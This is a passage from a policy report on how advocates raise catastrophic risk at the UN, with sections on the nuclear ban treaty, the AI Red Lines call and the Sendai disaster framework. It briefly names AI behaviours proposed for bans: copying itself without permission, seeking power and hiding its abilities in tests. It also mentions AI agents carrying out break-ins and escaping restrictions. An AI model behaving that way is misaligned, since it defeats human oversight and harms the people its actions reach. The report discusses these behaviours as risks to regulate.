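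SI described its method as "pull" and "push". To pull, it asked UN staff what they needed for a proposal and supplied it, usually as a report or briefing. To push, it took ideas from researchers and tried to interest officials and diplomats in them through meetings, retreats and dinners. It also planned to have researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere contribute to the same papers instead of sending competing ones.

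Most of the effort went into the advisory board on multilateralism and the Global Risk Report. An SI staff member became a research fellow at the UN University's policy research centre, which supported the board, and was to write papers on how to "future-proof" its recommendations. Set against later events, SI's aims fared as follows:

| Process | What SI wanted | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | Recommendations that took account of the long term | The board's 2023 report called for better anticipation of dangers such as AI and biological risks |
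| Global Risk Report | An accurate account of catastrophic and existential risks | A survey whose severity scale could not separate a large disaster from extinction |
| Global Digital Compact | Attention to the safety of very advanced AI | Promises of a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI |
| Declaration on Future Generations | Coverage of extreme risks and of people born up to and beyond 2100 | A definition that includes everyone who does not yet exist and will inherit the planet |
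| Special envoy | A role that covered extreme risks and unborn generations | The Declaration notes the idea without asking for an appointment |

SI claimed little influence. Four months after its first plan, it reported that it was "well connected" to the UN staff responsible for several proposals and was receiving requests. It had made these contacts before governments began to negotiate the texts in the table. SI planned to evaluate its impact and costs later.

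The plan was much stronger on UN officials than on governments. SI marked the entry for building diplomatic support "TBD" for all five processes in the table, although it listed an alliance of member states, focused on the global South, among its other projects. SI recognised this weakness, noting that no country had yet come forward to champion the proposals and that Russia feared "selected elites" would set the agenda of the Summit of the Future. It was too optimistic in describing *Our Common Agenda* as adopted by the General Assembly, which had only welcomed the report and asked for consultations on it.

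Good contacts in Guterres's office could help with the proposals his staff could carry out on their own, but the proposal for an envoy for future generations needed a government willing to spend months arguing for it.

### The campaign for a nuclear ban treaty

Opponents of nuclear weapons won support from governments by drawing attention to the harm these weapons do to people. In 2007 a doctors' organisation, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which grew into a coalition of several hundred groups in about 100 countries. Diplomats had long discussed nuclear weapons mainly in terms of deterrence and the balance between the great powers, which left most countries with little to say. ICAN and the Red Cross talked about burns, radiation and hunger. The Red Cross argued that no one could adequately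 help the survivors of a nuclear explosion, which gave every government a reason to join the discussion.

The campaign's allies first got the humanitarian argument into an agreed text. The 2010 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons, which sympathetic governments could then quote. In 2012 Switzerland read out a statement on these consequences for 16 countries. Other governments read out similar statements at later meetings, and the number of signatories had reached 159 by 2015. Joint statements commit governments to very little, so signing one was an easy first step for hesitant countries.

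Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014, where scientists, aid workers and survivors presented evidence. Attendance rose from about 127 governments at the first to 158 at the third. Austria ended the third with a pledge to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and more than 120 countries eventually joined the pledge. Meanwhile, members of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) lobbied in capitals, briefed delegates and suggested wording.

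The sponsors' decisive move was to take the issue to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The UN's usual body for disarmament treaties, the 65-member Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, works by consensus and has not produced one since 1996. In 2015 the Assembly set up a working group, which voted 68 to 22 in August 2016 to recommend negotiations. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the resolution to begin them. The United States wrote to its NATO allies urging them to vote no, and in the First Committee all of them did except the Netherlands, which abstained. Norway, which had hosted the first conference and helped to fund ICAN, voted no after a change of government. In December 2016 the full Assembly approved the talks by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions.

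On 7 July 2017, after only a few weeks of negotiation, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands, which had attended under pressure from its parliament, voted against, and Singapore abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and now has more than 70 parties. They may not develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let anyone station them on their territory.

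### Does a ban without the nuclear states matter?

On the day of the vote on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. Critics point out that the treaty has not removed a single warhead. The nine nuclear-armed countries still have about 12,000, and China's stock has more than doubled since 2017. Most supporters already belonged to regional nuclear-free zones, so the treaty did not require them to give up anything. Some critics add that it puts pressure on democracies, where campaigners can organise, and almost none on Russia, China or North Korea.

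Supporters reply that a ban works slowly, by making nuclear weapons shameful and harder to finance. Some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make them. The supporters' favourite precedent is the 1997 landmine treaty, which the United States never joined but largely followed for many years. That precedent has weakened. In 2024 the United States decided to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the treaty because of the threat from Russia. If a stigma gives way when governments feel endangered, it offers limited protection against nuclear war, which is most likely at those times.

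The ban treaty's parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. In a video message, Guterres warned that nuclear risks were rising and urged the remaining countries to ratify (allAfrica, *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'*, 2026). Governments sought progress on verifying disarmament and helping people harmed by nuclear use and testing (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks*, 2026). IPPNW, whose members had started the campaign nearly twenty years earlier, sent Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist, to address the governments (IPPNW, 2026). The parties agreed to help affected communities but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

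The first review conference of the nuclear ban treaty ended with a joint declaration (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). The NPT's members had failed to agree on a final document in May. The ban treaty's members were able to agree because the governments most likely to object to a strong text on disarmament do not belong to that treaty.

The campaign got the text it wanted, but nobody has shown that the text has made nuclear war less likely. The campaign's most useful result for catastrophic risk may be an indirect one, the scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. Ireland, one of the six countries behind the 2016 resolution, proposed the panel with New Zealand in 2024, and it applies the campaign's approach of asking what the weapons would do to people.

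### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN on 22 September 2025. It asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer or user may cross, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". The dangers it named included engineered pandemics, loss of human control, mass unemployment and the manipulation of children.

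More than 200 people and 70 organisations signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They included ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley organised the call. Senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but their chief executives did not, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

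*Transformer* also noted that the statement did not specify any red lines. Many of the signatories had backed an earlier statement that did, calling for bans on AI that copies itself without permission, seeks power, carries out cyberattacks on its own or hides its abilities in tests. Leaving out specific red lines probably made it easier to collect signatures from people with different worries, but it left diplomats without a text to negotiate. *Transformer* thought the call was unlikely to lead to concrete rules, mainly because of American opposition.

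That forecast has held up. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He was still asking them to begin discussions, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Less than four weeks of the year remain, so governments will miss the campaign's deadline. Even Guterres's timetable would run to November 2027. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

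The deadline was never realistic for a binding agreement on AI. Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) mentions the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, a much narrower subject, which took 12 years from a government's first proposal to its entry into force. The organisers could answer that AI is moving too fast for the usual timetable. An early date does create urgency, but it also gives opponents a visible failure to point to in January.

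The phrase "red lines" has spread further than the demand behind it. In July 2026, Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) used it at the Global Dialogue in Geneva to mean prohibitions on AI that threatens human rights. In September, Türk called for international red lines at the Human Rights Council and complained that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). A phrase that covers both loss of control and everyday abuses can attract broad support, but governments would still have to choose which lines to negotiate first. The closest they have come so far is the non-binding Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which 21 countries and the European Commission issued that month, by the count in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

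### What Together First learned from past reforms

Together First, a campaign for better management of global catastrophic risks, was run from the United Nations Association in Britain with money from the Global Challenges Foundation. It commissioned Daws's study before the UN's 75th anniversary to find out why earlier reforms had achieved so little.

Daws's central observation is that the world already has plans for most of these dangers. Governments fail to carry them out because their interests conflict, they do not want to pay, or they prefer not to think about the problem. An advocate should therefore look for what is blocking an existing plan and propose a way round it. Together First warned that, because no single authority runs the international system, "'big bang' reform proposals" without a path to adoption "will stay on the shelf". A credible proposal specifies who should act and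 where the money will come from, and it suits the particular danger. Changes in business and consumer behaviour, for example, matter a great deal for the climate but hardly at all for nuclear weapons.

Daws wanted UN bodies to prepare for dangers nobody has yet foreseen by building up reliable data and their ability to analyse and learn. He admitted that governments dislike paying for such work, partly because it produces no quick results and partly because a well-informed UN might criticise them. He also thought that reducing conflict and poverty and strengthening weak institutions would lower several catastrophic risks at once.

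Studies of the UN's high-level panels suggest that after a panel publishes its report, its members or their allies need to spend at least as long persuading governments to act on it as the panel spent producing it. The history of the AI advisory body fits this pattern, since its main ideas needed another 11 months of negotiation after its final report.

Daws also argued that political will can change when campaigners, officials and friendly governments work together. He cited the coalitions behind the landmine treaty and the International Criminal Court, and the 1 for 7 Billion campaign, which pressed for a more open process for selecting the Secretary-General. Advocates are still trying to influence that appointment. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of Guterres's successor is critical for AI governance.

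These lessons are sensible, but most rest on one experienced official's reading of well-known cases, and his examples of coalitions are all successes. Campaigns that built coalitions and failed would be just as informative. The nuclear ban campaign closely fits the advice about coalitions and agreed language, but it fits the advice to build on existing plans less well, because its sponsors bypassed the established disarmament forum and made a new treaty.

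### How anyone could know that a group changed a text

Advocates have reason to exaggerate their influence because donors want results, while diplomats have reason to play it down because their job is to represent their own governments. A claim of influence therefore needs evidence that does not come only from the group making it. The evidence should show that the group asked for particular wording before it appeared, and someone who took part in the drafting should be able to confirm where the wording came from. Establishing what would have happened without the group is much harder.

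The Pact for the Future's sentence on "catastrophic and existential risks" shows how hard it is to trace UN language to an advocate. Guterres had already used this language in *Our Common Agenda* in 2021, before SI wrote its plan, so SI cannot have introduced it. SI may have helped keep the phrase in the Pact, which was one of its aims. To show that, a researcher would have to follow the phrase through the Pact's successive drafts, find where a government tried to remove it, and learn who persuaded the negotiators to leave it in. The definition in the Declaration on Future Generations is even weaker evidence of SI's influence. It includes people born after 2100, as SI wanted, but almost any definition of future generations would include them.

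The case for ICAN's influence is much stronger. By about 2012, its members were pressing for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, even without the nuclear-armed states, when few governments openly supported the idea. The treaty's preamble acknowledges the efforts of non-governmental organisations, the Red Cross and the survivors of the atomic bombings. But many of the governments that voted for it had wanted nuclear disarmament for decades. The campaign probably did more to persuade them that a treaty without the nuclear-armed states was worth having than to change their views of the weapons.

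Public attention is the hardest effect to attribute to advocates. According to the Center on International Cooperation, speakers mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, compared with only five four years earlier. The Red Lines call came between the two debates, but so did the release of ChatGPT and the break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026, and either of those would have been enough to make ministers discuss AI.

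The Global Priorities Project recommended building international attention to existential risk, but called the impact extremely difficult to model. Every statement, report and training course it proposed might succeed and still change nothing, or one senior person might take up the cause and make a great difference. It also expected any such effort to stall several times before succeeding. That is probably true, but it means a failing campaign can explain its lack of results indefinitely.

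Advocates can reduce the problem by writing down beforehand what they want in a text, as SI did. A funder could then compare the seven proposals SI chose with the relevant ones it didn't pursue. The comparison would be imperfect because SI picked the seven partly for being tractable, so some of them would have done better even without its advocacy.

### Objections to outside influence

The people who fund this advocacy are unelected. The Global Challenges Foundation, which funded Together First, began with a Swedish investor's fortune, and the Omidyar Network Fund's money comes from the founder of eBay. Russia's worry about "selected elites" was self-interested, but others share it, as the complaints about the AI Panel's donors show. Advocates can reply that only governments vote, that any government can object to a text, and that oil companies and arms makers also lobby.

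This answers the charge that donors decide what the UN does, but it does not address their influence over what governments hear. A mission with no AI specialist depends on the briefings it is offered, and donors largely determine which briefings exist. Organisations can publish who pays them, which lets diplomats give their advice less weight. Donors could go further and give poorer countries' missions money to hire advisers the missions choose themselves.

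The field is also heavily concentrated in Europe and North America. The Global Priorities Project developed its recommendations at workshops in Oxford and Helsinki, with funding from Finland's foreign ministry. The research groups SI planned to involve were mostly in Britain, and the Red Lines organisers are based in Europe and the United States. Advocates often say they speak for people everywhere and for those not yet born, but SI acknowledged that under-resourced governments in the global South had "implicitly been tasked with speaking for future generations".

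The choice of remedy depends on who takes part in the discussion, even though the dangers are worldwide. At the Barbados summit, participants supported keeping frontier AI under human control, as Northern campaigners want. According to Xinhua, they also asked for shared pools of computing power for poorer countries, which the Red Lines call does not mention. The nuclear ban shows that wider leadership is possible. Four of the six governments that led the 2016 resolution were from Africa and Latin America, which made it hard for opponents to dismiss the treaty as a project of European activists.

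Advocates disagree about whether to use alarming language. Together First found the idea of catastrophic risk useful but warned that the term does not match how diplomats describe their work, so a group that insists on it may overlook what governments are already doing. The Global Priorities Project cautioned that efforts to raise awareness are very difficult to undo, and that careless framing could alienate the scientists whose help governments will need. SI, by contrast, feared that if advocates describe extinction in the ordinary vocabulary of disasters and development, officials may plan only for ordinary disasters.

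The campaign against nuclear weapons suggests that diplomats accept frightening language when it comes with specifics. Its central phrase was "catastrophic humanitarian consequences", and campaigners could point to Hiroshima, Nagasaki and nuclear test sites. Campaigners on engineered pandemics and AI have no comparable history, so they have to rely more on experiments, forecasts and near misses. They can still say which system might fail, whom it would hurt and what a government could do beforehand. Delegates can report those details to their capitals more easily than a warning about the end of humanity.

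## Raising catastrophic risk within existing agendas

Governments that never discuss human extinction still want fewer epidemics, secure food supplies and earlier warnings of disasters. Some advocates therefore ask UN bodies to deal with catastrophic risk under their existing mandates, in fields such as health, development and disaster reduction. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance tried this approach in the UN's disaster reduction programme. It won UN staff's support fairly quickly, but there is much less evidence that it changed what governments do.

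### The case for using existing mandates

A new mandate needs a sponsor, a place on the agenda, months of negotiation and usually money. An existing mandate already has staff, regular meetings and contacts in each government, and officials can often apply it to an extreme case without a vote. Ireland and New Zealand took a similar approach in 2024 when they proposed the panel on nuclear war under an existing agenda item.

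Existing mandates also let advocates appeal to things governments already want. *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (Baum, 2015) examines how far such appeals can go. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, accepts the usual philosophical argument for preventing extinction, which is that humanity might last for millions of years, so a catastrophe now could affect an enormous number of future lives.

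But Baum doubts that this argument persuades many people. He cites a study in which people discounted lives saved 20 years from now at 25% a year and lives saved 100 years from now at 8%. If those rates compound, one life saved today counts as much as about 87 lives in 20 years or 2,200 lives in a century. People who think this way are unlikely to make sacrifices for the distant future.

Baum suggests appealing to nearer benefits instead. Almost every catastrophe researchers have identified could happen soon, apart from a few astronomical ones such as the slow warming of the Sun. Someone who cares only about the next few decades therefore has reason to prevent a nuclear war.

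Many precautions also have "co-benefits", a term from climate policy for advantages unrelated to the main goal. Cutting emissions, for example, can also improve public health. Disaster managers have a related practice called mainstreaming, in which they build a precaution into something people are already doing. A town might allow for hurricane flooding in its ordinary planning instead of starting a separate programme. Baum gives examples of other benefits, and of costly measures that perhaps only concern for the far future could justify:

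| Risk | Other benefits of reducing it | Costly measure |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental change | Money, health, happiness | Cutting pollution at high cost |
| Emerging technologies | Less risk from other technologies | Giving up a technology |
| Large-scale violence | Money, less small-scale violence | Accepting more small conflicts |
| Pandemics | Better public health | Aggressive quarantine |
| Natural disasters | Protection from smaller disasters | Advanced refuges for survivors |

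Baum concludes that nearer benefits can justify most of the useful actions, which together address most of the total threat. He recommends starting with actions that require little sacrifice. He reasons about motives and does not test how governments respond, but his argument fits what diplomats say they can win support for at home. For example, *Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries* points out that catastrophes could undo decades of progress, which gives a development ministry its own reason to care about them.

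Public health is probably the best example. A laboratory that can identify an engineered virus is also useful in an ordinary flu season. The WHO already coordinates voluntary reviews of whether countries have the laboratories, surveillance and trained staff that the International Health Regulations require. An advocate who wants better defences against an engineered pandemic can support those reviews without mentioning extinction.

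The same approach has produced a plan for responding to biological attacks. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) describes a framework that sets out how more than a dozen organisations, including the WHO and Interpol, would divide the work. The support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention coordinates the project, and Canada pays for it. The framework is informal and non-binding, so officials could develop it while the convention's parties were unable to agree on inspections.

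Existing UN programmes also reach governments that have little contact with specialists in catastrophic risk. Sundaram and Mani found that authors in the United States and Britain wrote about 65% of the academic publications on existential and global catastrophic risk, while authors in Africa wrote about 1%. Health and disaster officials from every region already attend UN meetings.

### How much the UN discussed existential risk in 2020

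Before the disaster programme took up existential risk, the New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson searched the UN Digital Library for mentions of it. Their paper, *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers* (2020), reports 97 mentions, of which 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. The other 30 covered all other dangers and existential risk in general.

In a summary for Adapt Research, Boyd's consultancy, the researchers concluded that international bodies had not given these risks appropriate attention. They wanted member states to press for action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and very large volcanic eruptions, as governments had done for nuclear weapons and asteroids.

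The count understates the UN's relevant work, because officials can spend years on pandemics or food security without calling either an existential risk. It also doesn't measure quality, since a passing phrase and a detailed study can each count as a mention. Boyd and Wilson wanted later research to look beyond rhetoric at what governments were doing. The count is still a useful baseline for the UN's vocabulary. The same search today would almost certainly find more mentions, because *Our Common Agenda*, the Pact for the Future and several reports from the disaster office have all used the term since.

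Rhodes and Kemp found only a handful of studies of whether existing international law or the UN was fit to deal with catastrophic and existential risks.

### The Sendai Framework

The Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction is the UN's main agreement on disasters. Governments adopted it in Sendai, Japan, in March 2015. It is non-binding and expires in 2030. It sets four priorities: understanding risk, organising institutions to manage it, investing in resilience, and preparing to respond and rebuild. It also sets seven targets, four for reducing losses and three for improving national strategies, international cooperation and early warning.

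The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), based in Geneva, helps governments carry out the framework and collects their progress reports. Each country appoints an official contact, often in its civil protection or disaster management agency.

The framework covers "small-scale and large-scale, frequent and infrequent" disasters from natural and man-made hazards, along with related technological and biological ones. It sets no upper limit on their size. UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change*, a page introducing a study by the Simon Institute, places existential risk and technological hazards within the framework's scope. The UN's mandate was therefore broad enough to cover these risks, at least on paper, although people working on disaster reduction had mostly concentrated on natural hazards.

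### The midterm review, 2022–2023

Governments and UNDRR reviewed progress halfway through the 15-year framework, and the Simon Institute used the review to argue for more attention to AI and biotechnology. In May 2022 one of its leaders, Maxime Stauffer, made two statements on emerging technologies at the UN's main disaster reduction conference in Indonesia, which 3,000 people attended in person. UNDRR then asked the institute for a study of existential risk and technological change, and the institute responded with 30 strategies for governing AI and biotechnology.

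UNDRR published its report on the midterm review in March 2023. According to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, the report refers to this study several times and mentions existential risks, advanced AI and uses of synthetic biology that could be helpful or harmful. The UN's own review thus cited an outside group's work less than a year after the group's conference statement.

Two months later, governments met in New York to consider the findings. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who had led strategic foresight at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, told a panel that AI risk had no "obvious home within government, or within the UN system". He said the ministries most involved with AI usually wanted to promote it, so he asked disaster specialists to speak up about the dangers.

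Stauffer told the same meeting that "we don't necessarily need a new framework, or process," because the Sendai Framework already covered technological risks and governments needed to carry it out better. The institute had searched all the national reports submitted to the review and found that almost none mentioned technological risk.

That finding supports Stauffer's claim that the topic was neglected, but it also weakens his case, because broad wording had not been enough to make governments act. They had agreed eight years earlier to reduce technological as well as natural risks, but most had either done little about the technological ones or not thought them worth reporting.

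The review produced several texts, which differ in who agreed to them. UNDRR's staff were responsible for the report that mentioned existential risk. The official summary of the meeting records that panellists encouraged disaster specialists to "incorporate and advocate for technological risk management approaches". This was advice from speakers, not a commitment by governments. Governments negotiated a separate political declaration. The Simon Institute's account of its achievements quotes the summary and cites the report but does not mention the declaration. This suggests, but does not prove, that the institute won no new commitment on extreme technological risk in the declaration.

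Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–19 May 2023* (2023) lists the review meeting's main themes as better governance, investment in resilience, and prevention. Many delegates also stressed that disaster planning was essential to the UN's development goals. For most of them, then, the review was about development and familiar disasters, and technological catastrophe was a side topic.

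### Which hazards could become global catastrophes

The disaster office went further later in 2023, when it published its briefing note on hazards that could escalate into catastrophes. Stauffer and colleagues started from a list of 302 hazards that UNDRR and the International Science Council, a worldwide association of scientific bodies, had compiled. The list included floods, pesticides, infectious diseases and cyberattacks. The researchers asked experts in UNDRR's networks which of these hazards could lead to a global or existential catastrophe, and used 254 responses.

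For each hazard they worked out what share of the people who answered thought it could escalate that far. All 26 who answered about international armed conflict thought so, compared with 38 of 77 (49%) for flash floods. The researchers dropped any hazard with fewer than five answers, then selected the ten with the highest level of agreement:

| Type | Hazards selected |
|---|---|
| Geological | Volcanic gases and aerosols |
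| Biological | Deadly pandemics; antimicrobial resistance; harmful algal blooms |
| Technological | Nuclear weapons and nuclear winter; radiation; infrastructure disruption; hazards from internet-connected devices |
| Social | International armed conflict; environmental damage from conflict |

Respondents also named climate change and AI as dangers, though neither was on the UN's standard list of hazards. Stauffer and colleagues treated both as drivers that could worsen many other hazards, and suggested that the next update of the list take account of them.

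The selection method is crude. A hazard rated by only five people, all of whom considered it dangerous, would rank above one that 60 out of 61 people considered dangerous, and agreement that a hazard could escalate does not show how likely or deadly the result would be. This may explain why harmful algal blooms made the list while asteroids, which were among the 302 hazards, did not. Algal blooms can poison seafood and ruin fish farms, but it is hard to see how they alone could kill 10% of humanity. For nuclear winter, by contrast, the researchers cite an estimate of up to 5 billion deaths from hunger.

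The note is more useful on what the worst hazards have in common. They tend to grow quickly, cross borders, damage several systems at once and overwhelm emergency services. Some also erode the trust that governments need in order to cooperate. Stauffer and colleagues connect each feature to a weakness in current arrangements and illustrate it with a past disaster:

- Fast growth exposes slow preparation, as when the WHO and the affected countries were late to respond to Ebola in West Africa.
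- Damage across several sectors exposes poor coordination, as it did between Japan's regulators, its government and the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011.
- New technology can outpace the rules. In 2011 two research groups created bird flu strains that spread more easily among mammals, and the argument about controls followed.

If dangerous hazards share these features, governments can look for measures that would help with several of them, including hazards nobody has foreseen. Stauffer and colleagues call for "circuit-breaker" actions to slow or stop a disaster before it spreads. They also argue that preparing for realistic worst cases would help countries withstand ordinary disasters.

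That reverses Baum's argument that ordinary precautions also reduce catastrophic risk. Both arguments hold for some measures, such as disease surveillance and backup communications. But a town can prepare well for floods without learning how to feed itself through years of failed harvests. Stauffer and colleagues acknowledge that none of their past examples was a global catastrophe, so it is uncertain how well the lessons apply to a disaster a hundred times worse.

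The note was also less of a UN product than its cover suggests. Only one of its seven authors worked for UNDRR. The UN supplied a mandate, a network of experts and its name, while the Simon Institute, an advocacy organisation, supplied much of the labour and money and paid for the literature review and the survey. An existing mandate still saves a great deal of effort, but it does not guarantee that staff have time for a new subject.

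### What came after the 2023 note

UNDRR followed the note with online discussions. One session of its *Global Risk Dialogue* covered what the findings meant for national and international institutions. In another session, on research, organisers asked scientists to study the hazards that could set off a worldwide chain of failures.

In May 2025 Lalitha Sundaram and Lara Mani of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published their review of the field, which UNDRR and the International Science Council had commissioned as background for the 2023 note. Sundaram and Mani warned that some institutions may not realise that a danger in their field could reach a catastrophic scale. Even for biological and nuclear weapons, where rules are relatively advanced, they thought it unclear whether anyone planned for the most extreme outcomes.

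The documented results of the 2023 note are publications and meetings. It is unconfirmed whether the note changed any UN budget, disaster programme or national plan. UNDRR relies mainly on voluntary contributions, so a government or foundation would probably have to fund a sustained programme on extreme risks.

At least one country, the United States, has put catastrophic risk into law. Its Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires officials to assess catastrophic risks and account for them in national disaster planning. The research organisation RAND published the first assessment for the Department of Homeland Security in 2024. The act was passed before UNDRR's note came out, so the note can't have been the cause, but it shows that legislators can make extreme risks part of the job of existing disaster officials.

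### Why frequent disasters come first

Disaster officials have good reasons to concentrate on floods, storms and earthquakes. These happen often, voters remember them, and a new embankment or warning siren can save lives within a year. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* notes that national risk assessments have traditionally overlooked global catastrophes.

The Sendai targets strengthen this preference. For deaths, governments compare the average rate in 2020–2030 with the rate in 2005–2015. Suppose a hazard has a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing 800 million people. Over the long run, it would kill an average of 800,000 people a year, far more than the tens of thousands who die in natural disasters in a typical year. But there is a 98.5% chance that it would not happen during the framework's 15 years, in which case preparing for it would not improve a country's figures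 for deaths.

Stauffer and colleagues want governments to add worst cases to the contingency exercises they already hold, and to repeat those exercises periodically. This would be cheap, and it would give officials a set time to consider catastrophes that rarely happen. Asteroid specialists have shown that it can work. NASA and the US emergency agency FEMA have run a series of exercises in which officials respond to an imaginary impact. Sundaram and Mani report that these and similar international exercises revealed a need for better coordination between countries, and that specialists are now setting up a working group on disaster management.

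Even with the exercises, preparations for rare catastrophes still compete for money with protection against frequent disasters. A disaster minister with a limited budget will usually choose the flood wall, and in a poor country that floods regularly this may well be the right choice. Existing agendas therefore work best for precautions that cost little or also help with frequent disasters. They work less well when a rare danger needs its own expensive preparations, such as the refuges in Baum's table.

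### Who would be responsible

Even a well-funded disaster agency deals mainly with consequences. It cannot license an AI company, inspect a biological laboratory or decide when to use nuclear weapons. Stauffer and colleagues accept this, and write that central parts of government probably need to handle global catastrophic and existential risks so that these risks do not become another burden on disaster authorities.

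That conclusion is awkward for a publication of the UN's disaster office, because the office's national contacts often work in those same authorities. A message from Geneva can get no further than a disaster agency, because the agency has no power over the ministries that promote AI, pay for virus research or command the armed forces. Sundaram and Mani found it almost impossible to establish who would have the duty to act in a global catastrophe. Smaller disasters suggest that this duty would mostly fall to national governments.

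One answer is to split the work within each government. A prime minister's or president's office could take responsibility for the risk and settle disputes between ministries, while the disaster agency ran exercises and planned for the aftermath. Cass-Beggs proposed a more modest role for disaster specialists, asking them for a "strong voice" on AI. They know how small failures combine into large ones, and they have less reason than a technology ministry to play down the dangers.

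The same division exists inside the UN, and governments did not accept the Emergency Platform, which was meant to help with it. Using existing mandates better can improve each part of the response, but someone still has to coordinate them.

### When a risk loses its meaning

Adding a subject to an established programme can also dilute it, as the Simon Institute feared. The 2023 list shows how this could happen. Antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs used against them, contributed to nearly 5 million deaths in 2019. It deserves a great deal of attention, but it has been on the UN's agenda for years. If "catastrophic" comes to mean any serious global problem, an agency can report progress on catastrophic risk without doing anything new about the dangers that could kill hundreds of millions of people.

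Advocates can reply that a narrower list would attract fewer governments. Many countries that see nuclear winter as somebody else's responsibility already worry about drug-resistant infections, and cooperation on those could build laboratories and working relationships that would help in a deadlier outbreak. This is reasonable as long as officials consider the extreme case separately. They could ask whether each project would still help if 10% of humanity were at risk. Laboratories might, but a public campaign about taking antibiotics correctly probably would not.

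Dilution is a particular problem for existential risk because extinction leaves no survivors to help. Disaster programmes put much of their effort into response and recovery, which are valuable after almost any other catastrophe. Only measures that prevent a catastrophe, or keep some people alive through it, can avert extinction.

### When the nearer benefits point the other way

Artificial intelligence is the hardest case for Baum's approach because the nearer benefits can be an argument against precaution. Better disease surveillance gives a government healthier citizens as well as protection from a rare pandemic, but slowing AI development may require it to give up economic growth, better medical care or military strength.

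India's representative, Pramod Kumar Mishra, made a similar point at the 2023 meeting. He agreed that AI carried risks, but compared it with nuclear energy and the internet, which had brought both benefits and dangers. He asked whether governments wanted to create a fear that AI could "destroy the whole world" or to encourage its development. Many developing countries would probably ask the same question, because they have received few of AI's benefits so far.

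Stauffer answered by linking the two aims, telling the meeting that reducing AI risk had to "go hand in hand" with closing the digital divide, the gap between countries in access to technology. Such a bargain could win votes, but it would cost more than the co-benefits Baum describes. Safer AI does not automatically give a poor country computing power, so richer countries or companies would have to provide it.

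Some AI precautions also have near-term benefits. Better computer security protects hospitals and banks from criminals as well as from an AI agent that has escaped its restrictions. Incident reporting helps companies learn from ordinary failures. Governments could take up both under existing work on cybercrime or technical standards. But most of the benefit of limiting the training of the most powerful models lies in preventing a disaster that many governments consider unlikely.

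### Whether words change what governments do

Diplomats can easily add existential risk to a report because doing so commits nobody to much. Even a binding text can have little effect. The International Health Regulations are binding, but before COVID-19 many countries applied them only in part, did not know them well enough or deliberately ignored them. The Sendai Framework is not binding, so a reference to existential risk in a staff report is unlikely to have more effect.

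Stauffer gave another reason for doubt in his own speech, where he said research showed that democracies, autocracies and international organisations change their budgets only in response to disasters. If that is right, advocates can spend years getting a risk into UN documents without changing any budgets until a disaster happens. He concluded that serious prevention would mean transforming institutions, which is hard to reconcile with his view that no new process is necessary.

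The strongest argument for approaching UN agencies before a disaster is that when a disaster loosens budgets, governments usually turn first to organisations they already know. After COVID-19, they amended the International Health Regulations and negotiated the Pandemic Agreement through the WHO. An agency that has already studied an extreme risk, tested a plan and got to know the right officials can make a proposal within weeks. Advocates who approach the UN only after a disaster will have to do that work while governments are in a hurry. No one could act after an extinction, and lessons from a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would come far too late.

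UN agreements can also help before a disaster if they set targets that officials can measure. Governments will have to decide what replaces the Sendai Framework when it expires in 2030. One new target could be the number of countries that have tested a plan for at least one global catastrophe, such as a long interruption in food imports. Countries could meet this target cheaply and before any catastrophe happened, and doing so would also help them with smaller shocks. National reports would then show whether governments had acted. The 2023 review could not show this for technological risk because almost no national reports mentioned it.

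## Creating new institutions

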